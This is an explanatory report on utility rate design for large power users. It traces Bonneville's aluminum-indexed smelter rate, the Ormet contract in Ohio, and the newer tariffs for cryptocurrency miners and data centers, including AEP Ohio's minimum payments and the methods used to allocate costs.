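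The 1986 notice gives the ceiling as 28.6 mills in one place and 28.8 in another, but 28.6 is almost certainly correct. Bonneville Power Administration's *Administrator's Final Record of Decision* (1991) includes a later version of the rate with a ceiling of 21.9 mills and a plateau of 16.1, both lower than in 1986 because that version charges separately for peak demand. The ceiling had to move by the same number of mills as the plateau, so it should also have been 5.8 mills above the plateau in 1986. The plateau was then 22.8 mills, which puts the ceiling at 28.6. The floor supports this reading. It started 7.8 mills below the plateau and rose by an extra mill every two years, so it should have been 5.8 mills below the plateau by 1991, as it is in the later version.

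A Northwest smelter needed roughly 8 kilowatt-hours to make a pound of aluminum, so a change of one mill (0.1 cent) per kilowatt-hour in the power rate changed its costs by about 0.8 cents a pound. When aluminum fell from 61 to 60 cents a pound, the lower power rate made up about four-fifths of the smelter's loss. When aluminum rose from 72 to 73 cents, BPA took about 0.6 cents of the gain through a higher rate. This insurance was generous but covered a narrow price range, and the smelter bore all of any further drop below 53.2 cents.

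BPA adjusted the two ends of the plateau each year as the cost of making aluminum changed. It used national cost indexes rather than the smelters' own costs, because a smelter that cut its costs would otherwise have lost part of the saving through a higher power rate. From the sixth year, the upper end also depended on the average aluminum price since the rate began. BPA included this rule so that, if aluminum stayed cheap, smelters would start paying extra at a lower aluminum price.

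The rate was voluntary, which limited how strict BPA could make its terms. BPA studied a more cautious version with smaller discounts but concluded that smelters would probably turn it down. A more generous version would have kept slightly more capacity running, but with a greater chance that BPA would collect less than at the standard rate. BPA also studied a "take-or-pay" clause, under which smelters would have owed money for power they did not use, but left it out of the proposal it sent to FERC. It kept the right to end the rate after five years if conditions changed.

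The Northwest Power Act of 1980 gave the smelters long-term contracts in return for higher rates. It also barred BPA from charging them less than they paid in 1985. BPA judged the variable rate mainly by the total revenue it expected over ten years, so it could accept a low rate in a bad month. FERC gave interim approval on July 31, 1986, and later gave final approval for seven of the ten years. Every smelter that bought from BPA chose the new rate.

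### Who gained and who carried the risk

Aluminum prices recovered in 1987, which benefited BPA. In the first 52 months, through November 1990, the rate was at or above the plateau for 38 months, including 23 at the ceiling. BPA estimated that it would collect $230 million more over five years than it would have at the standard rate. The closed smelter at The Dalles, Oregon, also reopened, partly because of the rate, according to BPA.

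The extra revenue came mostly from high aluminum prices, which BPA did not control. If prices had stayed low, the smelters would have paid less, and BPA, which must recover its total costs, would eventually have raised rates for everyone, mainly the public utilities and the households they serve. The floor limited this risk. For every 1,000 average megawatts of smelter load, a full year at the floor would have brought in $68 million less than the standard rate, and a full year at the ceiling $51 million more. Other customers faced a somewhat larger possible loss than gain, but tying the rate to aluminum prices made the smelters more likely to stay open and keep paying for power.

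By 1991 the case for the variable rate was weaker, because BPA expected to have little or no surplus power. It forecast that keeping the rate from 1993 to 1996 would raise revenue from smelters by $19.6 million but reduce its overall net revenue by $19.2 million, since it would have to buy power to supply them or forgo other sales. BPA called the loss too small to distinguish from zero, which is fair for a forecast covering $7.8 billion of revenue. The smelters put the total gain over ten years at $249 million or more, so even they expected little from the second five years. High aluminum prices had also raised the average that determined when smelters would start to pay extra, so a rule that BPA had adopted to protect itself from low prices now widened the plateau in the smelters' favor.

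BPA nevertheless declined to use its five-year exit and extended the rate to the end of the contracts. Several customer groups took part in the case, and none objected. BPA's reasoning was sensible in one respect, because companies had probably invested on the assumption that the rate would last. But BPA had protected itself against changes in the price of aluminum and not against changes in the price of electricity, which were the next threat.

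### Cheaper power elsewhere and the 2000–2001 resales

In the mid-1990s, surpluses pushed wholesale power prices below the rates of the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA). Some smelters used an escape clause in their contracts to buy cheaper private power, according to a history of the industry (Hanners, 2024). Afraid of being left with power it could not sell, BPA cut its wholesale rates by 15 percent. In a notice, BPA (1995) blamed competition for a "fundamental and significant change" in the market. A settlement with most of the parties extended the variable rate by three months, to September 30, 1996, while BPA worked on new rates.

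Hanners reports that smelters' new contracts from this period included an even better escape clause, the right to resell power they did not use. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Power Sales Agreement* (1995) with Columbia Aluminum includes an exhibit setting fees for such resales, so BPA plainly knew they could happen. The right probably looked cheap to grant at the time, because power that costs more than the market price can only be resold at a loss. It also made signing up for several years of supply easier for a smelter. But if market prices rose, the smelter would get the profit from reselling its power, even if it made no aluminum.

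Wholesale power prices rose in 2000 during the West Coast energy crisis and were more than ten times their usual level for about seven months, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Kaiser Aluminum bought power for its Mead smelter near Spokane at $22.50 a megawatt-hour and sold it back to BPA for $555 in December, making about $47 million that month, according to Living Economics, which cites the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*. At $555, the electricity needed to make a pound of aluminum was worth about $4.40, while BPA's rate planners were assuming an aluminum price of 68 cents a pound.

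Oil & Gas Journal's *Third Northwest aluminum firm reduces output to sell power* (2001) reports that Golden Northwest Aluminum, which owned smelters in Washington and Oregon, expected about $400 million from reselling power through September 2001. That was nearly as much as all direct-service industries combined had paid BPA in 1992. Norsk Hydro said it would also sell electricity instead of metal.

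Shutting the smelters was right during the shortage, because California needed the power far more than the world needed the aluminum. By the earlier test, too, they should not have run, since the market price had gone far above the standard rate. The objection is that the smelters got the money when BPA paid enormous sums for power it had just sold cheaply, though they had done nothing to earn the difference except hold a contract.

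Part of the money went to workers. Kaiser laid off 400 people at Mead for ten months, and its contracts required it to spend the profits on improving the company and on laid-off workers, who got up to 70 percent of their pay plus medical benefits, according to a news report reproduced by EconEdLink. The smelter at Columbia Falls, Montana, planned to sell power to cover full wages and benefits through 2001, which would cost about $30 million.

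Smelters without resale rights had less bargaining power. Minutes of the Aluminum Industry Study Group (2001) record that by January BPA had offered to buy back their power. That June, BPA agreed to pay smelter operators $20 a megawatt-hour to stay closed, partly to cover wages, according to GlobeSt's *smelter owner agrees to stay offline* (2001). The $20 and the $555 come from different months and different contracts, so the difference overstates what BPA could have saved. Still, BPA could evidently get a smelter to shut for a small fraction of the December price if the company could not resell its power.

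BPA kept trying to link rates to the price of aluminum. Berwager, Oliver and Clark testified that for the period from October 2001, its staff proposed a new indexed rate averaging 23.5 mills for companies that had supported a compromise with BPA and 25 mills for those that had not. The difference is odd, since a company's position in a negotiation has no obvious effect on the cost of serving it. By the middle of the decade, BPA had turned to a simpler protection. It offered the three remaining aluminum companies 560 average megawatts for 2007 to 2011 with the total cost capped at $59 million a year, or about $12 a megawatt-hour if they took all of it (Bonneville Power Administration, 2006). Opponents later challenged BPA's smelter contracts in court.

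### Ohio's arrangement with Ormet

Ormet ran an aluminum smelter at Hannibal, Ohio, and bought its power from AEP Ohio. In February 2009, with aluminum prices low, it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for a special contract, which is a rate agreement for one named customer outside the standard tariff. The commission approved a modified version, to run through 2018, and set out the terms in its July 2009 *Opinion and Order*.

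From 2010, the contract had Ormet calculate a target price and an indexed rate each year. The target price was the aluminum price at which Ormet could pay the full tariff and still have the minimum cash it needed to operate and to pay "legacy costs" such as pensions. If aluminum was at or below the target, Ormet paid the indexed rate, which was the most it could pay while keeping that minimum. If aluminum was above the target, Ormet paid the tariff plus 2 percent, or plus 5 percent if the price was more than $300 a tonne above the target. The commission raised these premiums to 4 and 8 percent from 2012.

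BPA cut its rate by a fixed amount for each cent that the price of aluminum fell, and used national figures for production costs. Ormet's rate instead depended on Ormet's own need for cash, so the company had less reason to economize. As proposed, the rate also had no minimum.

The difference between what a discounted customer pays and what it would have paid under the tariff is called delta revenue:

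Delta revenue = (tariff rate − rate paid) × megawatt-hours used

In Ohio, AEP could collect most of the delta revenue, the gap between Ormet's full bill and what it paid, from its other customers. An association of industrial users estimated what Ormet's original proposal might cost them. Ormet would pay the full tariff rate of $44.24 a megawatt-hour only if aluminum sold for at least $2,843 a tonne. At the market price for future delivery, $1,602 a tonne, the delta revenue for 2010 would be $283 million. The state's consumer advocate and another industrial group got a similar figure of $281 million. Ormet's full bill would have been about $204 million, so they showed that the company would pay nothing and receive $77 million for using electricity.

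Ormet called this an unlikely worst case and cited a forecast that aluminum would reach nearly $2,000 a tonne by the end of 2009. The forecast was a reasonable objection to the size of the estimate, but it gave little reason to expect the premiums. Even at $2,000, aluminum would have been more than $800 below the price at which Ormet could pay the full tariff, let alone a premium.

The commission agreed that the contract needed limits. It set a maximum discount for each year, starting at $60 million, and let AEP collect no more than $54 million a year from other customers, a figure the commission's staff had based on Ormet's payroll. Ormet also had to keep 650 full-time employees, and each month its maximum discount would fall by $10 million for every 50 jobs below that number. At $54 million, other customers would pay about $83,000 a year for each job the contract guaranteed.

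The discount may have been worthwhile for the region. Ormet presented evidence that the plant provided $195 million a year in pay and benefits, including jobs at other businesses, and that its operations brought in $6.7 million in taxes. Opponents pointed out that higher electricity bills would destroy jobs elsewhere, but none estimated how many. The consumer advocate also wanted to limit the discount to $32 million, the wages of workers who lived in Ohio. The commission refused, reasoning that the jobs were in Ohio wherever the workers lived.

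AEP appealed to recover all the money it lost on the discounts. In 2011 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the arrangement and ruled that the commission, not the utility, has the final say on such contracts, according to Justia's *In re Application of Ormet Primary Aluminum Corp*.

### Deferrals, refusal and closure

The commission had reserved the right to end the contract if Ormet had not started paying premiums by April 1, 2012. Aluminum never reached the target price, so Ormet never paid a premium, and it used the maximum discount every year. The commission could therefore have ended the contract, but it let the contract continue.

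In October 2012 the commission went further and let Ormet postpone paying two months of power bills, about $27 million. AEP could collect up to $20 million of that from other customers if Ormet never paid. The commission warned Ormet that any further request would need a detailed plan showing that it could survive without those customers' support. Ormet filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, and in August the commission let it postpone up to $10.5 million more.

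By then Ormet was asking for a new deal. It wanted to receive its remaining discounts early, get additional help, and buy power from other suppliers from January 2014 while it built its own gas-fired plant. It put the extra cost at $56.1 million, while AEP's estimate was $117 million. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *Opinion and Order* of October 2013 granted the early discounts, capped part of Ormet's power price at $50 a megawatt-hour through 2014, and refused most of the rest. The schedule of maximum discounts changed as follows:

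| Year | Set in 2009 ($ million) | Revised in 2013 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60 | 60 |
| 2011 | 60 | 60 |
| 2012 | 54 | 54 |
| 2013 | 44 | 66 |
| 2014 | 34 | 54 |
| 2015 | 24 | 0 |
| 2016 | 14 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 294 | 294 |

The commission refused mainly because other customers would carry too much cost and risk for too little benefit. AEP and its customers had spent $218 million on the discounts since 2010, and a typical household was paying roughly $2 a month toward them. The discount Ormet wanted for 2013 was larger than its annual payroll, and Ormet's promise to protect jobs would end when the discounts did. Its power plant was behind schedule, and no supplier had firmly agreed to serve it. Ormet had also promised to buy only from AEP through 2018, and AEP had arranged its supply accordingly. The commission recalled that Ormet had left AEP in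 the 1990s when power on the open market was cheap and returned when it became expensive.

Ormet announced it would shut down immediately and expected the closure to affect another 600 people. Ormet (2013) said the commission had merely rearranged help it had already promised. The company also said AEP's industrial rate had risen from $39.66 to $60.83 a megawatt-hour since 2009, while regional wholesale power prices had fallen more than 10 percent.

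Ormet's complaint about the rate had merit. If it used the contract maximum of 540 MW all year, that increase would cost it about $100 million annually, well above the largest discount it ever received. Once the discount reached its limit, a contract linked to the price of aluminum gave Ormet little protection from a rising tariff. But AEP's other customers had faced increases too, and Ormet had chosen exclusive supply when that suited it.

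The evidence also suggests that closure would cost other customers little. AEP calculated that they would save $34 million in discounts in 2014 but lose most of Ormet's contributions to other charges, for a net cost of $0.46 million a month. The cost might have been higher, because AEP warned that it would probably seek a significant increase in one of those charges. The workers and the town would lose far more, and the commission had to weigh their losses against the bills of customers who had no say in how Ormet was run.

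The refusal is some evidence of independent judgment, since many of the letters the commission received, from public officials and others, supported Ormet. That evidence is weaker than it looks because Ormet's situation had also changed. The commission had granted nearly all of the company's earlier requests, but Ormet was now bankrupt and had needed free electricity since March. In 2014 the two Ormet orders became exhibits in Missouri, where the Noranda smelter was seeking its own discount.

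### Which limits worked

The yearly dollar limits did the most to protect Ohio's customers. Without them, the formula could have cost more in 2010 alone than the discounts actually cost in nearly four years. BPA's floor similarly protected customers in the Northwest, with the advantage that it worked automatically, so nobody had to refuse a struggling employer to enforce it.

Ohio's limits were less firm because the commission could change them. It had allowed AEP to postpone collecting the $6 million a year by which the $60 million discount exceeded the $54 million limit, so customers would still have owed that money later, with interest. In 2013 it let AEP collect $66 million in a single year, reasoning that customers would have paid the same total eventually. But they would have paid that total only if Ormet had survived to use the later discounts. Moving the discounts forward meant paying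 more to a company that was about to close, although it closed too soon to use the whole amount.

The premiums offered little protection because they were small and started only at a high aluminum price. At full operation, the largest possible premium was about $17.5 million a year, so it would have taken more than three years of maximum premiums to repay one $54 million discount. BPA's smelters, by contrast, started paying extra at a price the market soon reached, and they paid up to 25 percent above the standard rate.

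The job condition had a different weakness. It gave Ormet a strong reason to keep 650 people while the plant was running, but the only penalty for employing fewer was a smaller discount. Ormet needed the discount to survive, so reducing it could have eliminated the remaining jobs, and the penalty had no effect once the plant closed.

Neither BPA nor Ohio's commission made sure a departing smelter would pay the costs it left behind. AEP asked for a $61 million termination fee if Ormet moved to another supplier, but Ormet was already bankrupt and said the fee would put it out of business. The commission had also given up some security in 2009, when it let AEP return Ormet's cash deposit. Ormet had argued that getting the deposit back would reduce the discount it needed.

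## Separate rate classes and minimum payments for miners and data centers

Ohio's commission spent years revising a contract that covered only Ormet. A utility with dozens of miners or data centers waiting for power can't easily handle each one that way. Many utilities have instead created rate classes, whose terms apply to every customer that fits a written definition, including future applicants. The newer classes also address the main gap in the smelter contracts by making customers pay for at least part of the equipment built for them, even if they stop using power.

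### How to define a class

Utilities often define a rate class by something they can measure, because a definition that names an industry invites complaints of discrimination. For its 2016 class of server farms and similar operations, Chelan County's public utility district kept the test it had used to narrow its first pause, 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, or an average of about 29 watts per square foot. A mining machine of that period was the size of a shoe box and drew 1.35 kilowatts, or about 11,800 kilowatt-hours over a full year. An operator would therefore need 47 square feet of floor per machine to stay under the limit. Because a miner with a cheap, empty warehouse might do this by including unused floor, Chelan counted only the space the equipment actually used, as determined by its staff.

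Size is easier to measure, but a size limit is also easier to evade. Idaho Power, which required a special contract above 20 MW, worried that a miner would split one large operation into several smaller ones. AEP Ohio's data-center tariff counts affiliated companies' new loads together, which works if the utility can find out who owns the companies. A size limit also applies to steel mills and car plants, whose owners may object that they did not cause the problem.

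Some utilities add a test based on load factor, which is a customer's average demand divided by its peak. A site that averages 24 MW and peaks at 30 MW has a load factor of 80 percent, so it would meet a 75 percent minimum. If it briefly raised its peak to 33 MW, its load factor would fall to 73 percent and the test would no longer cover it, though it would probably pay more for peak demand. The test is useful mainly because most data centers meet it and most factories don't, not because steady use is a problem. BPA had valued the smelters for their steady use. The *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025) from EPRI, an electric industry research institute, describes many such tariffs as essentially designed for data centers, even though the tariffs don't name them.

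The risk that a customer will leave is closest to what regulators worry about, but they cannot measure it with a meter. Idaho tried to define it with a list of traits, which led to a dispute over how much discretion the utility should have.

### Chelan's upfront charge

During Chelan's first moratorium, staff estimated that connecting a new server operation would require an investment of about $420,000 per megawatt, according to *Chelan County PUD Tweaks Rate Proposal for High-Density Loads* in the trade newsletter Clearing Up. Existing rates included only about $215,000 per megawatt, recovered over 30 years. Without a new rate, other customers would have had to cover the difference.

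Staff first proposed to handle the risk through an energy rate of 5.036 cents per kilowatt-hour, which reflected the market price of power. In March 2016 the commissioners preferred a lower rate of about 4.57 cents, which reflected the cost of producing the power, plus an upfront payment for the extra investment. By June staff had set the payment at $190 per kilowatt, as Clearing Up's *Chelan PUD Closes In on New High-Density Load Rate* reports. A 3 MW operation would therefore pay $570,000 before it could connect.

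The upfront charge is safer for the utility than a promise to pay later, because the utility already has the money if the miner goes bankrupt. But Chelan's charge of $190,000 per megawatt covered less than half of the investment, leaving $230,000 to recover. If existing rates recovered their $215,000 share evenly over 30 years, a miner that left after five would have paid back only about $36,000. The remaining $194,000 of the $230,000 would be a stranded cost unless another customer could use the same equipment.

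The new rate took effect in January 2017, and the price of Bitcoin rose steeply later that year. By early 2018 Chelan had formal applications for more than 200 MW, about as much as its average load, according to Chelan County PUD's *Cryptocurrency Staff Report*. The upfront charge did not cover the cost of the energy itself. Chelan had already committed most of its surplus hydropower to long-term sales and expected to have only about 24 average megawatts to spare in a year of normal river flow. When its load forecast rose unexpectedly in early 2018, it had to buy power for each of the next three years. If it bought that power at market prices and sold it to miners at the cost of running its dams, other customers would bear any loss.

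Staff therefore returned to market pricing. They proposed an energy charge of 2.31 cents per kilowatt-hour plus the market price, which they estimated at 3.02 cents including a small fee. With the monthly demand charge, a miner running constantly would pay about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus the upfront payment. In residential areas, where some miners had created fire hazards by installing machines in apartments, the demand charge would rise from $5.50 to $15 per kilowatt in April 2020. The commissioners adopted a new cryptocurrency rate that December.

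Staff did not claim that the proposed rate would keep miners away, and thought it might even attract some because it was still low by national standards. That would be acceptable as long as the miners covered their costs, but staff admitted they lacked the data to say precisely how much constant use strained the district's wires.

The proposed class applied to cryptocurrency and blockchain operations and to any other load the district judged similar, based on traits such as portability and sensitivity to volatile prices. Such a broad definition is hard to evade, since spreading machines over a larger floor no longer helps. It also gives the district wide discretion over which businesses count as similar.

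New York's municipal utilities had already taken the same approach to energy costs. In March 2018 the state commission approved, with modifications, a special rate that the New York Municipal Power Agency had designed largely for cryptocurrency miners. According to Chelan's staff, the rate charged the new customers directly for the extra power bought to serve them, partly because sharing that cost would have raised other customers' bills significantly.

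### Idaho's test for customers who might leave

Idaho Power asked for a separate class in November 2021, after 17 cryptocurrency operators had inquired about roughly 1,950 MW. The class covered customers of up to 20 MW that could relocate quickly in response to short-term economic signals and that also met at least four of seven criteria:

- high energy use for the space occupied
- a high load factor
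- equipment that is portable and easy to spread across sites
- rapid growth or reduction in load
- sensitivity to volatile commodity or asset prices
- membership of an industry that could quickly become a large share of demand
- no credit history or proof of financial viability

Most of Idaho's wording closely matches Chelan's, but Idaho required the ability to move and several other traits, while one similarity might be enough in Chelan.

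Customers in the class would pay for energy at the estimated cost of Idaho Power's next unit of supply, taken from its long-range plan. The utility could also interrupt their service on summer weekdays, for up to 225 hours a year, without compensation. A miner could still run for at least 97.4 percent of the year. Because the interruptions would come at peak times, Idaho Power could acquire less generating capacity for customers who might soon leave.

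GeoBitmine, a company that planned to heat greenhouses with waste heat from mining, asked the state commission to reject the class. It argued that the criteria were vague, that the utility had too much discretion, and that the rate discriminated between old and new customers. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission (2022) replied in *Order No. 35550* that state law let it consider any relevant difference in how customers use power, including how easily they can leave. GeoBitmine was itself an example of this mobility, having first asked about more than 20 MW at a site in Pocatello and then switched to a smaller operation in Aberdeen.

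GeoBitmine's complaint about vagueness was stronger. The criteria listed in the order have no numbers, so an applicant with a "fairly high" load factor still depends on the utility's opinion. But with a precise threshold, miners would know exactly what to avoid.

Another company, 2140 Labs, objected that Idaho Power had no customers who would belong to the class. The commission answered that businesses are better off knowing the terms before they choose a site. That is a good reason to act early, since Chelan's server operators had complained that the district was changing the rate after they had invested. But acting early meant relying on forecasts and newspaper articles rather than records of how these customers used power.

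GeoBitmine won one point. The commission had approved interruptions without compensation four months earlier, but it now found too little evidence to justify them and barred Idaho Power from using them until a further case had settled what payment, if any, was fair.

### Ohio's minimum payments

AEP Ohio's data-center tariff relies less on cash at the start than on a long contract. The case produced two rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed one on October 10, 2024, along with the manufacturers' energy group. AEP Ohio signed the other on October 23 with the state commission's staff, the official consumer advocate, Walmart and others, according to PUCO (2025), the state commission. Walmart (2025) later filed the full order in a Florida rate case, and it sets out the two proposals side by side:

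| Term | Technology companies' proposal | AEP Ohio's proposal, which the commission adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any new load above 50 MW where AEP Ohio proves a shortage of transmission | Data centers with new load above 25 MW |
| Growth period | Up to 4 years, starting at 30% of contracted capacity | Up to 4 years, starting at 50% |
| Contract after growth period | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
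| Highest minimum payment | 75% to 85% of contracted capacity, depending on length | 85% |
| Exit fee | One year's charges on the shortest contract, none on the others | Three years' minimum charges |
| Capacity a customer can transfer | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |

PUCO voted 5–0 for AEP Ohio's version (*Minutes of the Commission Meeting*, 2025). Existing data centers keep their old terms unless they expand by more than 25 MW.

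The central term is the minimum demand charge. A customer pays each month for its demand in kilowatts, and below a certain level the charge stops falling. For a large data center the rule is, in effect:

Billed demand = the larger of actual demand and 0.85 × contracted capacity

Suppose a data center has contracted for 200 MW but draws only 80, and the charge is $8 per kilowatt each month, a price chosen for illustration:

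| Rule | Billed demand (MW) | Monthly charge | Charge per kW used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand only | 80 | $640,000 | $8 |
| Earlier minimum of 65% | 130 | $1,040,000 | $13 |
| New minimum of 85% | 170 | $1,360,000 | $17 |

The 65 percent figure for the old tariff comes from Vorys.

AEP Ohio's data center tariff sets minimum payments on a sliding scale. The minimum is about 60 percent of contracted capacity for a customer just above 25 MW, 77 percent at 75 MW, and 85 percent at about 117 MW. A smaller customer can owe more than these figures because it must also pay for at least 85 percent of its highest demand in the previous 11 months. News reports, including Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*, omit the sliding scale and describe a minimum of 85 percent for all large new data centers.

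The new minimum makes it expensive to reserve more capacity than needed. If the same data center had contracted for 100 MW, its monthly charge would be $660,000, less than half as much. A data center that uses at least 85 percent of what it reserved pays the same as any other large customer. But many data centers draw well below that level, so they would have to reserve less or pay for capacity they don't use. An Amazon witness argued that data centers need some margin because cooling needs change with the weather and companies design for the worst case.

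### Leaving early or going bankrupt

A data center can leave early by paying an exit fee of three years' minimum charges (about $49 million in the example above), but only after it has completed five years beyond the growth period. Because the contract then has three years left, the fee equals the minimum charges the customer would have paid by staying. If the customer leaves later, the fee is larger than the remaining minimum charges. The exit option therefore saves the customer little or nothing in minimum charges, and the contract is close to a full commitment for up to 12 years.

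Even a 12-year contract is short compared with the life of a power line. In the earlier example of a $300 million investment depreciated over 30 years, the utility would still have $180 million on its books when the contract ended. The tariff protects other customers against a data center that never arrives or closes quickly, but if many close in year 13, those customers will again depend on someone else needing the capacity.

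A long contract also gives little protection if the customer is a subsidiary with no money. Data centers rated below A− by S&P or A3 by Moody's must provide a parent company guarantee, or cash or a letter of credit equal to half the minimum charges under the contract. The 200 MW data center would owe about $131 million in minimum charges over the eight years after the growth period, so its collateral would be at least $65 million. The commission changed this part of the settlement to let a financial sponsor meet the requirement if it also signs the contract.

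Opponents said collateral was unnecessary because AEP Ohio knew of no customer above 25 MW that had gone bankrupt in the previous ten years. That period excluded Ormet, which had a contract for up to 540 MW and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, about two years before the period began.

The tariff also limits resale. A customer with unused capacity can ask AEP Ohio to assign up to a quarter of it to another data center, but may not profit from the transfer. The commission worried that the rival proposal, which set the limit at 50 percent, could create an illegal market in capacity. Resale had been lucrative for BPA's smelters, although they resold energy rather than capacity on a power line.

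### Would the payments cover the cost?

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, offered the most specific evidence on whether Ohio needed stricter terms. Its witness calculated that, assuming 6,407 MW of new data centers on eight-year contracts with a 60 percent minimum, they would pay at least $2.1 billion in present value, while one new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years. On those figures, the old 65 percent minimum would have been more than enough.

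AEP Ohio replied that it might need three lines, and the witness agreed that this would change his result. If each line cost the same, the total would be $3.6 billion. Raising the minimum from 60 to 85 percent would increase guaranteed payments to about $3 billion, which still wouldn't cover that total. The case for the higher minimum depends heavily on how much AEP Ohio would have to build, and the evidence on that was limited. Sidecat, a Meta subsidiary, complained that the utility had produced only a one-page summary of three planning scenarios.

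The Ohio Manufacturers' Association said in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that neither AEP nor the commission had supplied an analysis showing that the minimum payments would protect other customers. The association's witness had testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association also quoted AEP telling investors that contractual minimums, mostly in Indiana, were increasing the company's revenue.

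A minimum payment is supposed to bring in more revenue from large customers, so AEP's remark doesn't show that anyone else will pay more. But other customers benefit only if the money reduces their bills, and the manufacturers had a better argument on this point. The settlement they signed would have credited both exit fees and minimum payments against transmission costs. The adopted version requires AEP Ohio to propose a way to return exit fees and forfeited collateral to customers, but has no matching rule for ordinary minimum payments. Those payments may still lower other customers' bills when the commission next adjusts rates. Two wholesale suppliers, Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power, raised a similar concern about their own customers, and the commission said wholesale rates were outside its authority.

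### Is a data center different from a factory?

Ohio law forbids a utility to charge customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions. The technology companies said AEP Ohio therefore had to prove "actual and measurable differences" between data centers and other large customers, a phrase from a 1979 Ohio Supreme Court decision. The commission applied an easier test from a later case, under which the utility needed only a reasonable basis for treating customers differently.

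It gave several reasons for finding one. Data centers accounted for 4,000 of the 4,400 MW of new load that central Ohio customers had signed for by the time of the case. They run near full capacity all day, and some "mobile" data centers can move. More efficient technology or a change in the market could also reduce demand from many of them at once.

The last reason is the most persuasive. The Northwest's smelters shut down at almost the same time, which supports it. Constant operation is a weaker reason, since smelters also run around the clock. Mobility applies to mining machines in shipping containers, but hardly to a large data center with its own substation.

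The commission also cited Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming, which had approved separate classes for cryptocurrency miners. In the Idaho case, however, both the utility and the Idaho commission's staff had contrasted miners with traditional data centers, which invest heavily in their sites. The case is good precedent for treating a risky industry separately, but it does little to show that data centers carry the same risk as miners.

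In Indiana, AEP Ohio's sister company, Indiana Michigan Power, reached a unanimous settlement whose terms applied to all customers above a certain size, not just data centers. Indiana's commission approved it in February 2025. Opponents of the Ohio tariff asked why AEP Ohio couldn't do the same. The company answered that the Indiana utility owned generation and could sell spare output to recover some of its costs, while an Ohio utility with an unused power line could not. That explains why Ohio might want stricter terms, but it doesn't explain why they should apply only to data centers.

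Georgia also used a size threshold. In January 2025, its commission let Georgia Power set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, including minimum bills and contracts of up to 15 years, according to Power Magazine. A size-based class is probably safer in court than one that names an industry, but a large new factory must then accept terms that regulators wrote with data centers in mind, even if the local grid has room for it.

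In 2025, Dominion Energy's Virginia utility proposed a compromise, a GS-5 class for new customers with demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75 percent, which would include most large data centers and leave out many factories. EPRI lists a 14-year contract and minimum payments based on 85 percent of contracted demand for transmission and distribution and 60 percent for generation. If a data center contracted for 200 MW but drew only 80 MW, Dominion would bill it for 170 MW of transmission and distribution and 120 MW of generation. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because, as AEP argued, a utility can sell power from a spare plant more easily than it can find a use for a spare line.

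Dominion also proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $300 million for the same customer, several times the amount in the Ohio example. The Virginia contract would also cover power plants, which AEP Ohio does not build for its customers. A customer that left early would owe the minimum charges for the rest of its contract.

### The appeal and the 2026 order

In September 2025 Ohio's commission rejected requests from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the manufacturers to reconsider its decision, News 5 Cleveland reported. The manufacturers appealed to the state supreme court on November 3, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision* (2025). They fear that a utility could use the same reasoning to single out factories next. In March 2026 the consumer advocate filed a brief defending the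 tariff, according to Scioto Post.

The outcome may depend on which test of discrimination the court applies. If AEP Ohio needs only a reasonable basis for treating data centers differently, the concentration of new load in one industry is probably enough. If it has to measure the difference in cost or risk between a data center and a similar factory, the one-page summary will be a weakness in its case.

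The commission has dealt with a risk that the 2025 tariff did not address. Ohio customers can choose their electricity supplier, and the local utility buys power at auction for those who don't. If a very large data center switched to this default service, suppliers would have to buy more power at short notice. They can protect themselves by bidding higher prices, which every household on the default rate then pays. AEP Ohio proposed a separate auction for data centers in 2024 but dropped the idea in its settlement, and the commission left the matter for a later case.

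In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a new request from AEP Ohio and ordered additional protections (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*). PUCO said the aim is to keep the cost of supplying data centers out of other customers' default rate. Minimum payments cannot do this because they cover the grid capacity a customer reserves, not the price of the electricity it uses.

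## Dividing the cost of new plants and lines

A minimum payment makes a data center pay the share of costs that the regulator has assigned to it. If that share is too small, other customers cover the rest even when the data center meets its contract. Regulators set the shares through cost allocation, and their choice of method can shift tens of millions of dollars a year in costs from one group of customers to another. Researchers disagree on whether large new customers have raised or lowered household bills.

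### How a cost-of-service study works

A utility usually bases its proposed allocation on a class cost-of-service study, which has three steps. Analysts first sort costs by function: generation, transmission, local distribution and customer service. They then classify each cost by its cause. The cost of building a power plant depends largely on the highest demand it must meet, fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, and billing costs depend on the number of customers. Finally, they divide each cost among customer classes using a matching measure, such as share of peak demand for the plant, share of kilowatt-hours for fuel and number of customers for billing.

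Classification leaves a lot of room for argument. A nuclear plant costs far more to build than a gas turbine of the same size because it will produce cheap energy all year, so part of its construction cost could reasonably count as an energy cost. The choice matters most for customers that run day and night. Suppose households use 600 MW at the annual peak but average 300 MW over the year, while a data center uses 300 MW constantly. They have to share $90 million a year of plant costs:

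| Method | Data center's share | Data center pays | Households pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak demand | 300 of 900 MW (33%) | $30 million | $60 million |
| Share of energy used | 300 of 600 average MW (50%) | $45 million | $45 million |
| Share of peak demand, if the data center cuts to 150 MW in the peak hour | 150 of 750 MW (20%) | $18 million | $72 million |

A large customer that can predict the peak hour can therefore reduce its bill cheaply by using less power in that hour. Martin and Peskoe (2025) point out in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School study, that this can lower power prices for everyone but also makes other customers pay part of the large customer's share of infrastructure. Households may gain overall if the cut in demand lets the utility put off building a plant, but if the plant already exists, they pay $12 million more.

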